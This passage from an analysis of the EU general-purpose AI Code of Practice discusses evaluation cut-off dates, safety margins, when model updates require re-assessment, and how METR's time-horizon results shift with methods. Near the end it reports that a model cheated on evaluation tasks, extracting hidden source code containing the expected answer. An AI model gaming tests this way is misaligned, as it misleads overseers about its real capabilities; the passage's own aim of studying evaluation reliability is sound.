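- CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of vulnerabilities from start to finish, and appears to be the most expensive of the three.

If the provider's model clearly fails the easy test, a better version of the hard test published on 9 November would probably not affect the decision, so the provider can leave it out with a short explanation. If the model passes the easy test and does moderately well on the middle one, the new method could settle whether the release is safe, and the provider should use it even if that means releasing in December. The cases between these are harder. Mougan and colleagues concede that nobody yet has a settled way to compare how informative two evaluations are, and that the final balance requires a normative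 judgment.

The feasibility rule is the most defensible of the three, provided that the provider must show why it could not use a method. It works better with cut-offs set a fixed number of days before release. A provider might close the list of benchmarks and harnesses 25 business days before release and the list of prompts five days before, and reopen both if the release is delayed by more than two weeks. The cut-offs would not apply to anything new that could reverse the risk decision.

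The Code offers a presumption of compliance to providers that, among other things, give responsibility for risk assessments to a senior manager who does not also run research or product development. That manager should decide the cut-off, since a head of product has an incentive to close the list early. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) contains a legal analysis of these roles and a checklist for assigning them.

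Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that deciding when to stop testing shapes a model's safety profile, yet providers don't have to disclose it as a decision. This criticism is fairer for companies that haven't signed the Code than for signatories, which must keep track of key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request. But the Code does not specifically ask for a cut-off date, and a signatory can record that it tested until 20 November, for example, without explaining why it chose that day.

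### When a method becomes state of the art

Even the feasibility rule needs a date on which a new method becomes part of the state of the art. Under the Code's definition, that could be the day someone posts a paper.

The Commission has elsewhere used a definition that takes longer to include new methods. Its request for European AI standards, quoted in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), defines the state of the art as a developed stage of technical capability "at a given time", based on consolidated findings and accepted as good practice. This does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. On that definition, the harness of 26 November would not count for any release this year. A signatory can't simply rely on the Commission's definition, because the Code has its own, which places the state of the art beyond best practice. A provider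 that hasn't signed can argue for the Commission's definition with more confidence, at least until a court or the Commission says otherwise.

The April 2026 memo by Eder and colleagues falls between the two definitions. Its central claim is that the state of the art is the outcome of a process. The Future Society explains that, to go beyond best practice, a method needs validation from the wider community of experts and not only from providers. Anyone, including a university group or a civil-society organisation, can advance the forefront if their claim is robust. Peer review, independent reproduction or structured questioning of experts could establish this.

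On this view, the harness released on 26 November was only a candidate that day, and it would join the state of the art once others had confirmed that it works. That gives providers some protection against being judged by an unreviewed paper. But validation could take longer than the gap between two models, and misusers will not wait for peer review before they try a new harness. Under the separate duty to match misusers' elicitation skills, a provider still has to test against a jailbreak that the relevant attackers are using, even if it is too crude or too recent to qualify as state of the art.

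Eder and colleagues propose three tests for a candidate method, which they derive from precedents in EU law.

A method is available only if it is technically feasible for providers to adopt it. Partial disclosure can be enough, because fully publishing a method for eliciting bioweapons knowledge, for example, could be dangerous or make the method less effective. A technique that exists only as a proposal does not qualify. The rule is less clear when one company keeps a working method secret. The AI Office might learn of the method from that company's Model Report, but competitors could not adopt it, so on a natural reading it would not be available to them.

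Proportionality means that the method should offer the best effectiveness for its burden. Mougan and colleagues draw the same idea as a curve of evaluations that no cheaper evaluation can match. A new harness that is equally informative at half the cost displaces the old one. A harness that is slightly more informative but costs ten times as much joins the curve without displacing anything, and the regulator still has to decide whether the extra information is worth the cost. Eder and colleagues would let the precautionary principle justify the more expensive method where risks are high or uncertain.

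Independent experts must be able to verify a claim about the state of the art, which requires clear documentation and, for empirical tests, reproducible results. A provider's announcement that its own method is the best would not meet this requirement, nor would a rival's announcement that the method is out of date.

The proposed process has three steps. First, monitoring identifies gaps where current measures are weak or missing, for example after a new risk emerges. Researchers, providers and others then develop measures to fill the gaps and share their evidence with the AI Office. Finally, the AI Office, helped where necessary by the Scientific Panel of independent experts, decides on the update and announces it.

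The memo's five recommendations would enable the AI Office to do this. The Office would issue guidance on topics such as how to measure a method's effectiveness, open secure channels for submitting evidence, and empower the Scientific Panel to give opinions on disputed claims. It would also regularly collect advice from networks of researchers and government AI institutes. The fifth recommendation is the register, with restricted access to sensitive details.

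The guidance would carry some legal weight even without a change to the Code, because signatories recognise that the Code should be read in line with AI Office guidance on the Act. Until a register exists, The Future Society suggests telling providers what counts through the Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office meets the companies that signed the Code. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the July 2026 meeting covered how data on real use can complement pre-release evaluations. Outsiders, including companies that haven't signed, learn less from such meetings than they would from a public list.

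To settle arguments about cut-offs, each entry in the register would need a date of recognition and a start date for use, neither of which The Future Society mentions. If the AI Office recognised the new harness on 1 February 2027 and expected its use from 1 March, a provider releasing a model on 15 February would know it was not yet expected to use the harness. Each entry would also have to identify the version of the method, since an update to a harness can change the results as much as a new harness can. Entries would have to keep their old dates after a better method replaced them, so that someone judging a release two years later could see which methods applied at the time.

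Running such a register would take staff that the AI Office may not have. In a July 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute publishes with its copy of the Code, the experts who led the drafting worried that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following frontier developments. They asked for a foresight unit and continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology changes, and they supported expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people. If the register fell six months behind, providers might treat it as complete and stop looking for newer methods. The AI Office could reduce that risk by stating that the register lists the methods it certainly expects, and that providers are still responsible for methods that clearly pass the three tests but are not yet on the register. This would bring back some uncertainty, though less than there is now.

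### The safety margin

A provider that could not use the harness of 26 November may still have read that the harness doubles success rates on similar models, and it certainly knows that testing methods improve. Under Measure 4.1, it has to take that knowledge into account in its decision.

Signatories define risk levels in measurable terms, usually by what a model can do, and apply the safety margin when they compare a model with those levels. The margin has to allow for later gains in capability, abilities the testers missed, past errors in similar assessments, and safeguards that fail or are bypassed.

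For example, the invented model from the first section solved 4 of 40 hacking tasks, or 10 per cent, and the provider's level of concern was 25 per cent. Part of the uncertainty is statistical. If the 40 tasks are a random sample of all the tasks that matter, the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 4 to 23 per cent, so the true rate could be close to the level of concern.

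Under-elicitation adds to this problem. Suppose the provider has retested four older models with newer harnesses, and their scores rose by factors of 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 3. Dividing the level of concern by the average factor, about 1.9, gives a limit of about 13 per cent, which the model stays under, but dividing by the largest factor gives a limit of about 8 per cent, which it exceeds. The Code specifies only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk". Where the harm could be a large-scale attack on infrastructure, the largest factor is easier to defend than the average.

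In the example, the harness that appeared after release raised the score by a factor of 3.5. Nobody could have predicted that figure, but a provider that had used its own worst case would not have accepted the risk as it stood and would have had to add safeguards, restrict access or postpone the release. A regulator can criticise the provider that used the average without relying on anything published after release, because that provider already had the four retests on file.

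Multiplying scores is a crude method, and it fails when the score is zero, because the result is still zero. If a model solves none of 40 tasks, a rough statistical rule puts the upper limit of its true success rate at 3 divided by the number of tasks, or 7.5 per cent. Multiplying that limit by the worst-case factor of 3 gives 22.5 per cent, which is still below the level of concern. With only 20 tasks, the result would be 45 per cent, and the provider could not rely on the zero score.

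The margin also has to account for methods that are known to be coming soon. Measure 4.2 requires the provider to act before release if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. If a conference programme lists a paper on a much stronger harness for the week after release, the provider can't ignore the paper just because it isn't out yet. The provider could ask the researchers for early access, or limit the model's access to tools until it has tested the model with the new harness.

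Some improvements will exceed any reasonable margin, so the Model Report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the provider's justification would no longer hold. For this model, a useful condition would be "a published method more than triples success rates on comparable models". When someone publishes such a method, the provider has grounds to update its report, even though the evaluation was sound on the day of release.

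## When an update restarts the clock under EU rules

After release, providers continue to train their models, connect them to new tools and let them spend more time on each question, so an evaluation from the month of release may describe a product that customers no longer use. For signatories of the European Commission's Code, Measure 7.6 determines when a change calls for a new evaluation using the methods current at that time.

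A signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risks. These grounds can include a material change in how people use the model or in its capabilities, tendencies or affordances (the means it has for acting, such as tools and computing power). They can also include a serious incident or near miss, or the occurrence of a condition that the provider named in the report.

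The updated report must be based on a new full assessment, so the requirements of Appendix 3 apply again, and the state of the art is fixed at the date of the update instead of the original release.

If the provider deliberately changes the model and the change triggers an update, it must complete the assessment and the report before the changed version reaches the market. In all other cases, such as a customer's unexpected use, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" after the provider becomes aware of the ground for the update, but doesn't set a number of days.

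Many changes leave the provider's justification for accepting the risk intact. If a provider blocks a jailbreak the day after discovering it, it has deliberately changed the model, but the fix supports that justification, so the provider need not spend a month testing before it ships the fix. The jailbreak itself could still be a ground for an update if it showed that the safeguards were much weaker than the report claimed.

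### Training, tools, computing time and integrations

Suppose the provider that released its model on 30 November 2026 gives it another two months of post-training, which is training after the main run, for example on programming exercises or human ratings of answers. In this case the provider uses programming exercises. The old evaluation doesn't measure what the new version can do, and a model that solved 4 of 40 hacking tasks may now solve 12. If the provider expects a material change of this kind, it has to run the hacking evaluation again, with the harnesses and jailbreaks of early 2027, before customers get the new version.

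The Code lists "access to additional tools" among its examples of a material change, even though adding a tool leaves the trained model unchanged. A model that could only suggest commands can do much more once it can run them in a terminal.

A provider can assess new tools before enabling them, and Appendix 3 requires it to test the model in its expected use, including integrations that it has planned or only considered. If it tested the model with a terminal in November 2026 and found the risk acceptable, enabling the terminal in February 2027 should not undermine the justification. The AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as recruitment. A change that the provider foresaw in the initial assessment does not count as a "substantial modification" of such a system.

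Further training is much harder to clear in advance because the later version does not exist yet. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, knew of no technique that providers could use to calculate a limit on how far a given amount of fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that one would appear soon.

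Inference compute is the computing power a model uses to answer, as opposed to the power used to train it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws built around the scale of training could miss gains from models that reason for longer when used. The Code avoids this problem for released models by listing an increase in inference compute as a possible material change.

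Raising the limit on a model's computing power can increase its score substantially. Suppose every attempt at a hacking task had an independent 10 per cent chance of success. A model with enough computing power for ten attempts would solve 1 − 0.9^10, about 65 per cent, of the tasks. Real models gain less from repetition because they tend to solve some tasks reliably and others never, but a provider that raises the limit tenfold can't assume the old score still holds.

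Customers cause many of the changes in how a model is used. If a bank connects the model to its payment system, the provider has not changed anything, so its deadline is a reasonable time after it finds out. The Code requires providers to monitor models after release, with methods such as user feedback, dialogue with affected people and searches of public forums, so they cannot delay the deadline by not looking. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that data on actual use can feed into several steps of the risk assessment. Mondaq reports that the Office's first formal requests for information also covered monitoring of released models.

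The Code's rule against needless duplication means that a full assessment does not always require repeating every test. If the provider adds a terminal, it clearly has to repeat the hacking evaluation, but its November study of whether the model can manipulate voters in conversation may still be valid. The updated Model Report would then contain a hacking result judged by February's methods and a manipulation result judged by November's. The provider must be able to justify treating each old result as still appropriate, which gets harder as the results age.

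### The report every six months

A series of small updates can add up to a large change without any single one being material. Suppose the provider updates the same model once a month, and each update raises its true success rate on hacking tasks by 15 per cent of the previous value. The rate doubles in five updates, from 10 per cent at release to 11.5, 13.2, 15.2, 17.5 and then 20.1 per cent. Yet on a test of 40 tasks, the first update adds less than one solved task on average, which nobody could distinguish from chance.

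The Code therefore adds a deadline that does not depend on anyone noticing a material change. If a model is among a signatory's most capable on the market, the signatory must give the AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months, again based on a full assessment. For the model released on 30 November 2026, the next report is due by the end of May 2027. With 20 business days for testing and a week for the risk decision, the tests have to begin around 26 April. The hacking harness published on 26 November, too late for the release, would be five months old by then, and the provider could hardly justify leaving it out.

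A signatory does not have to provide this report if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last one. Better testing methods alone do not end this exemption, although they can be grounds for an update under the main rule. The exemption does not include the word "materially", so even the first monthly update in the example would end it. Read literally, it also means that if a provider leaves a model unchanged for eight months and then makes a minor change, the new report is immediately overdue, because the last one is more than six months old. A careful provider would prepare the report before making the change.

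The report is also unnecessary if the signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month. This spares it from assessing a model that will soon be surpassed, though the old model may stay on sale for years. Once the old model is no longer among the signatory's most capable models, the six-monthly duty also ends, and only the main rule can require another full assessment. If the successor is delayed by several months, the exemption lapses and the signatory must produce the report.

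The remaining exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for every systemic risk the provider has identified. If the model poses the same manipulation risk as the reference model but a greater hacking risk, the six-monthly duty continues in full.

### The same model or a new one

A signatory has to run a full assessment before a material update as well as before a new release. It still matters whether the updated model legally counts as new, because a new model has no earlier assessments of its own for the provider to reuse. The classification also determines who has to do the evaluating and whether the extra time for older models applies.

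Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), everything that comes from one large pre-training run, the stage that builds a model's general abilities, is the same model, as long as the original provider or someone acting on its behalf does the later work. "Version 4" and "version 5" would legally be one model if they came from the same run, even if the provider sold them as different products. Two models from separate runs are different even if they behave almost identically.

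The Commission chose this broad view because techniques such as merging the parameters of several versions make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. In its guidelines, it also expects providers to assess systemic risks throughout the model's life, with lighter ongoing work and more thorough measures "at regular intervals and before key decisions". Releasing a much more capable version is surely a key decision, so a provider that has not signed the Code can't argue that an old first release exempts a new version from fresh evaluation. The Commission also warns non-signatories that they may receive more requests for information, including about changes to their models.

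Different rules apply when another company changes the model. The test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the threshold of a third of the original training compute is only an indication of this. Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model trained with 4 × 10^25 floating point operations. If it uses another 1.5 × 10^25 for training, or 37.5 per cent of the original, it becomes the provider of a new model. If it uses 1 × 10^25, or 25 per cent, it normally does not.

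A company that does not know the original figure and can't estimate it must use a third of the legal threshold for systemic risk, currently about 3.3 × 10^24. In that case, the company that used 1 × 10^25 would count as a provider after all.

If the original model posed systemic risk, the law presumes that the new one does too. The company that modified the model has to notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties for a model with its own release date. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risk. For smaller modifications, the modifying company has no evaluation duty under Article 55, and the original provider may not learn of the change until something goes wrong. California's frontier model law avoids the question of descent by referring to a "substantially modified" version of a model.

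### Measuring how much a model has changed

The threshold of a third of the training compute is a rough proxy for whether the model behaves differently, which is what regulators care about. Pacchiardi and colleagues examined how to measure behavioral change directly in a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They wrote as outside experts, and the study does not represent the Commission's position.

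One of their direct methods compares capability profiles. Testers give each version a level in each of four cognitive domains and add up the differences. If the original has levels 3, 3, 2 and 4 and the updated version has 3.5, 3, 3 and 4, the distance is 0.5 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 1.5. A regulator could treat any version beyond a set distance from the original as a new model.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference, here 1, because it adds up over time. If five updates each move one domain up by 0.3, the distance from the first version to the last is 1.5. No single update would exceed a threshold of 1, but the series would. To catch this, testers have to compare each new version with the last one they fully assessed, rather than with last month's.

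Their other direct method compares answers question by question. It uses a score called CAPA, which takes the agreement between two versions and corrects it for the agreement that chance would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two versions each answer 80 per cent of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree on about 65 per cent, mostly because both would often be right. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, the score is (0.90 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.7. If they agree on only 70 per cent, the score is about 0.14, and the two versions are almost as different as unrelated models, despite having the same accuracy. The full method applies the same principle to the probabilities that a model gives to each option.

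Pacchiardi and colleagues favour capability profiles for deciding whether a model is new, since general-purpose models are defined by their wide range and profiles capture broad changes. Profiles are much less convincing for deciding whether to reassess a risk, because a model that improved only at designing pathogens could keep nearly the same profile while its most dangerous ability grew. They acknowledge that their profiles miss improvements confined to a few tasks, and leave measures of a model's tendencies for future work. A provider applying Measure 7.6 would learn more from comparing versions on tests for each risk.

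Because direct measurement takes a lot of testing, the study also considers proxies such as the cost, computing power and data used for a modification. These can be misleading because some fine-tuning methods adjust only a small set of added parameters and so cost far less than retraining the whole model. Removing an ability is also much easier than adding one, so the same amount of computing can have very different effects. To test a proxy, researchers would have to apply one method at several strengths to several models, measure how much each profile changed, and set a threshold only if the proxy predicted the change.

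Neither approach produces the threshold. Even an unchanged model varies somewhat from run to run, so the threshold can't be zero, and Pacchiardi and colleagues call setting it a policy choice that needs data on how many models each option would catch. They also don't count better prompts, added tools or longer sampling as changes to a model, because these leave its parameters alone. Under the Code, however, new tools and extra computing time can be grounds for a new assessment, so an update can require fresh evaluation even when the model hasn't changed by the study's test.

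### Relying on an older model's assessment

Appendix 2 of the Code lets a provider compare a later model with an accepted one, called the safe reference model. The later model may count as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk. Besides the exemptions already mentioned, the provider of such a model need not give outside evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of its Model Report.

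A model can normally become a reference only after the provider has completed a full assessment and delivered a Model Report to the AI Office. Models released before the Code's publication in July 2025 need neither, as long as the provider knows their characteristics well and there are no other reasonable grounds to believe their risks are unacceptable. A provider automatically meets the knowledge requirement for models it developed itself.

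A new model counts as similarly safe only if the provider cannot reasonably foresee it causing harm in a materially different way from the reference model. It must also score no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on the benchmarks the provider uses to compare them, both for general abilities and for the specific risk. Small increases are allowed if they do not materially raise the risk.

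A provider might release a small model in January 2027 that scores 6 per cent on a current hacking benchmark, where the model it released in May 2025 scores 7 per cent. By 2027 methods, the new model is no more capable than the old one. But the judgment that the old model was acceptable may rest on tests from spring 2025, or only on the absence of known problems. The date that governs the most important question, whether the old model was acceptable, can therefore be almost two years earlier.

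Appendix 2 does not rule out chains of reference models either. The small model could become the reference for a third model, which may be slightly more capable, and the third for a fourth. If each model is one percentage point better at hacking than the last, the gap after ten steps is 10 points, even though no single comparison has shown a material increase. A cautious provider would also compare every new model with the original reference.

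A reference model loses its status if new evidence gives reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The provider relying on it then has six months to find another suitable reference model or carry out every part of the assessment it had skipped. If the May 2025 model lost its status on 15 March 2027, the provider of the small model would have until 15 September.

The provider has those six months to replace the exemptions, but it cannot ignore a danger in the meantime. Evidence that the reference model is dangerous will often undermine the justification for the similar model too, and the provider must then update the similar model's Model Report within a reasonable time. Signatories may also keep a model on the market only while they judge its risks acceptable. If the evidence shows that both models can break into hospital networks, the provider has to act long before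 September.

### Models already on the market in August 2025

Article 111(3) of the AI Act gives providers of models released before 2 August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission says this rule "covers such models throughout their entire lifecycle". Because a provider's later versions count as the same model, the extra time seems to extend to versions released long after August 2025.

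Suppose a provider released a model in June 2025 and trained it much further in 2026. The new version may be more dangerous than many models that had to comply from the first day, yet on this reading the provider still has until August 2027. If another company had done the same training with more than a third of the original compute, it would have become the provider of a new model and had to comply at once. The Commission might object to this delay for a greatly changed model, but its own guidelines make that difficult. For the Code's signatories, the safer course is to treat a major update of an old model like any other major update.

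The guidelines relax some duties for older models, but not the duty to evaluate. Providers need not retrain a model or make it unlearn data where that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, as long as they explain this in their copyright policy and training data summary. They can still test a model in 2027 even if they can't reconstruct lost records of what it learned in 2023. If testing takes 20 business days and the decision takes a week, a provider would have to begin by late June 2027, using the methods available then.

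The deadline also closes part of the gap in Appendix 2. A model from May 2025 that now serves as a reference without a full assessment will need an evaluation by August 2027 if its provider keeps it on the market. If that evaluation shows unacceptable risks, the model can no longer serve as a reference, and providers that relied on it have six months to replace it, which could run into early 2028.

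## Re-evaluating an unchanged model when methods improve

A provider may have to re-evaluate a model that has not changed since its release. Measure 7.6 of the Code gives five examples of grounds for updating a Model Report, and the last concerns developments outside the model. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, these are developments that undermine the external validity of earlier evaluations, "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods", or otherwise suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

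Suppose three research groups publish work on hacking tests. One shows that models break into real company networks far more often than into the simulated networks used for testing. Another releases a harness that helps the same models solve more tasks. The third finds that a popular scoring script rejects correct solutions. Each result could make a provider's Model Report wrong even though the model hasn't changed.

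### When a better method is a ground for an update

Read literally, the example treats any material improvement in methods as enough reason to update a Model Report. If ten signatories each had five models on the market, one paper that materially improved hacking tests would require 50 updated reports, including some for small models that can barely write a working script.

A narrower reading fits the text better. The five examples illustrate the measure's opening condition, that the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe its justification has been materially undermined. The fifth example ends by mentioning developments that "for other reasons" suggest the assessment is materially inaccurate. This wording implies that a better method matters because it, too, can suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

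A provider often can't tell whether a new method undermines its justification until it has tried the method. If it could wait for certainty, it could avoid the duty by never running the test. "Reasonable grounds to believe" requires less than proof. The Code uses nearly the same words to protect employees who report information about systemic risks, and an employee doesn't have to prove a danger before reporting it. A provider likewise needs facts that would lead a careful evaluator to doubt the old result, such as large gains on comparable models.

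If a new method could plausibly change an important result, the provider must check whether it does. Whether the provider must then update the report depends on what the check finds.

Independent evaluators may test the model with improved methods before the provider does. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. If an evaluator runs the new harness and reports a much higher score, the provider can hardly claim to have no grounds for re-evaluating the model.

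The fifth example covers only developments that "have occurred", while the examples about capabilities and use also include changes that will happen. A method announced for next month is therefore not yet a ground under the fifth example, but the provider may have to act on it under its separate duty to deal with foreseeable risks.

### The exemption for unchanged models

The Code's exemption for unchanged models applies only to the six-monthly report. It is in the third paragraph of Measure 7.6, after the sentence that creates the six-monthly duty, and it releases signatories from doing "so", meaning from sending that report. The duty to react to a materially undermined justification is in the first paragraph, which has no exemption. Measure 1.2 also refers to both paragraphs when it lists the occasions for a full assessment.

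If the exemption covered both duties, the words about better methods would have almost no effect. They matter most when the tests improve but the model stays the same, because a material change to the model is already a separate ground for re-evaluation.

The provider has a better argument under Recital (c), which contains the rule against needless duplication. The rule covers assessments that are still "appropriate" to the model's risks, and Measure 1.2 applies it to parts of a full assessment. At first sight the rule conflicts with the trigger, since an assessment made with an outdated method hardly seems appropriate.

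The Code's glossary largely resolves the conflict. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. An evaluation can therefore remain appropriate after it stops being state of the art, as long as it still answers the question the provider used it for. A 2025 quiz showing that a small model knows almost nothing about pathogens may still answer that question years later. The recital allows the provider to keep that result but doesn't excuse it from asking whether the result still holds.

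### How quickly the provider has to react

The "reasonable amount of time" for an update starts when the provider becomes aware of the ground for it, which may be before the public does. Independent evaluators who test a model after release must follow the provider's disclosure procedure, and the provider may delay publication of their findings by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases. If an evaluator reports to the provider on 4 May 2027 that a new harness triples a model's hacking score, and the paper appears on 15 June, the period starts on 4 May.

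Evaluators' schedules give some idea of how long the work takes. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the measurements page of the non-profit evaluator METR, one evaluation on its established set of software tasks typically takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 test runs should need only about a day, but the software often breaks, some tasks need repair, and people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. Before Claude Opus 5.5's release in September, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access to the model and tested it on five tasks.

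A defensible schedule for re-evaluating the model released on 30 November 2026 might take seven weeks, ignoring public holidays. The provider learns of the harness on 4 May and tries it on the model by 11 May. The result is worrying, so it runs a complete hacking evaluation over 20 business days, ending on 8 June, and decides on the risk by 15 June. Under Measure 7.7, it then has five business days, until 22 June, to share the confirmed update with the AI Office.

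If the check on 11 May already shows that the risk is unacceptable, the provider has to restrict the model or strengthen its safeguards at once and finish the report afterwards. A provider that takes more than six months would be slower than the Code's routine reporting cycle and would need an unusual reason.

### How far results move when only the method changes

METR has re-measured some of the same models several times, which makes its work the best available evidence of how much a method matters. Its main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

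p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50 per cent.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates for 14 models, using new software and a larger set of tasks. The number of tasks rose from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. GPT-5's time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, or 55 per cent, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, or 57 per cent. METR notes that the new estimates generally fall within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals were wide. GPT-5's ran from 68 to 281 minutes. The new estimate for the GPT-4 version was just below its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

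Most of this change came from a better method, because the additional long tasks measure strong models more precisely. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. Part of the change came from correcting errors, since METR removed or rewrote tasks that were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. METR also believes that the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the new figures measure a slightly different quantity.

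METR ran five models on the old tasks in both its old and new testing software. This is close to a controlled experiment on elicitation, because the models and tasks stayed the same. In the new software, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. METR compared scores task by task and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old software. It concluded that the old software's prompts and tools probably suited them. With the larger set of tasks, o3 scored almost the same in both versions.

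Neither piece of software was better for every model. Since the Code requires elicitation that minimises underestimates, a provider in METR's position should rely on the set-up in which the particular model performs better, unless random variation explains the difference.

The harness, the software around a model, can have a much larger effect on its score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the benchmark's neutral harness and 99.9 per cent with one that rival developers can't use. The comparison wasn't a controlled study, and the puzzles don't measure a systemic risk.

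Until 3 March 2026, METR's statistical procedure mistakenly penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For the strongest models, which still succeed at most tasks in the set, a flatter curve crosses 50 per cent at a longer task. When METR (2026) removed the penalty's effect, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent.

METR also tried other choices it considered reasonable. Excluding publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR also recalculated the horizon as if the same model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the estimated horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, because the curve no longer had to stay flat to account for a few failures on easy tasks. Most of the alternatives stayed within the confidence intervals, and METR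 considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's usual rule counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, about 24 times the first figure, from the same runs.

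METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It tested the model under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post, but says it didn't change any of its conclusions as a result.

| What changed | Model | Result before and after | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks, new software | GPT-5 | 138 → 214 minutes | Mostly a better method |
| More tasks, new software | GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 → 3.6 minutes | Mostly a better method |
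| New software only | GPT-4o | 9.2 → 6.0 minutes | Different elicitation |
| Harness only | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 → 99.9 per cent | Different elicitation |
| Penalty removed | Recent models | Up to 20 per cent shorter | Corrected error |
| Public tasks excluded | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min → 7 h 11 min | Different convention |
| Scoring of cheating | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | Different convention |

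Methods keep changing quickly. By February 2026, a month after enlarging its task set, METR (2026) described the set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do almost everything in it. In November, METR's staff published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. A better method can therefore also reveal a weakness that older tests missed.

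### What each kind of change means for the governing date

A better method that appears after release leaves the original evaluation sound and affects only how long the provider may rely on it.

A corrected error is different because the result was already wrong on the day of release, so the provider can't defend the number by pointing to that date. The provider may still have a good defence against a fine, because an error can go unnoticed even in a widely respected method. A provider that used METR's procedure in January 2026 would have inherited the error, even though METR publishes its analysis code. The Code's fifth example covers this case, whether or not the correction advances the state of the art, because it refers to a materially inaccurate assessment.

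A different scoring convention does not become right on a particular date. Counting cheating as failure was defensible before June 2026 and still is. The provider should choose the convention that fits the risk it is assessing and apply it consistently. If the risk is hacking, a model that breaks into the test's own software has arguably demonstrated that ability, so scoring the attempt simply as a failure would hide the most relevant evidence. A provider that changes its convention after seeing an unwelcome score should report the result under both conventions.

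### A test for "materially"

The Code doesn't define "materially". Since the duty depends on the justification for accepting the risk, the most useful test is whether the new result would have invalidated that justification had the provider known it. The result could do so by reaching a risk level that the provider had defined as unacceptable, or by using up the safety margin below that level.

Take the earlier model that solved 4 of 40 hacking tasks, or 10 per cent. Its provider's level of concern was 25 per cent, and with its safety margin it accepted scores up to about 13 per cent. With a new harness, the outcomes are as follows:

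- At 5 solved tasks, or 12.5 per cent, the model is still within the limit. The improvement is not material, and the provider can keep its report as it is.
- At 6 to 9 tasks, or 15 to 22.5 per cent, the model is below the level of concern but has used up the margin. The provider has to update the report and either add safeguards or explain why a smaller margin is now enough.
- At 10 tasks or more, the model has reached the level of concern. The provider can no longer accept the risk on the old grounds and has to act before it finishes the paperwork.

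In the middle case, a provider that wants to accept the smaller margin has to say so and give its reasons in the updated Model Report. It could object that the margin exists to allow for better methods, so using part of it shows that the margin worked. This objection has some merit, because a stronger test leaves less ability undiscovered, and a smaller margin may be appropriate afterwards. But methods will keep improving, and the old justification relied on the original margin.

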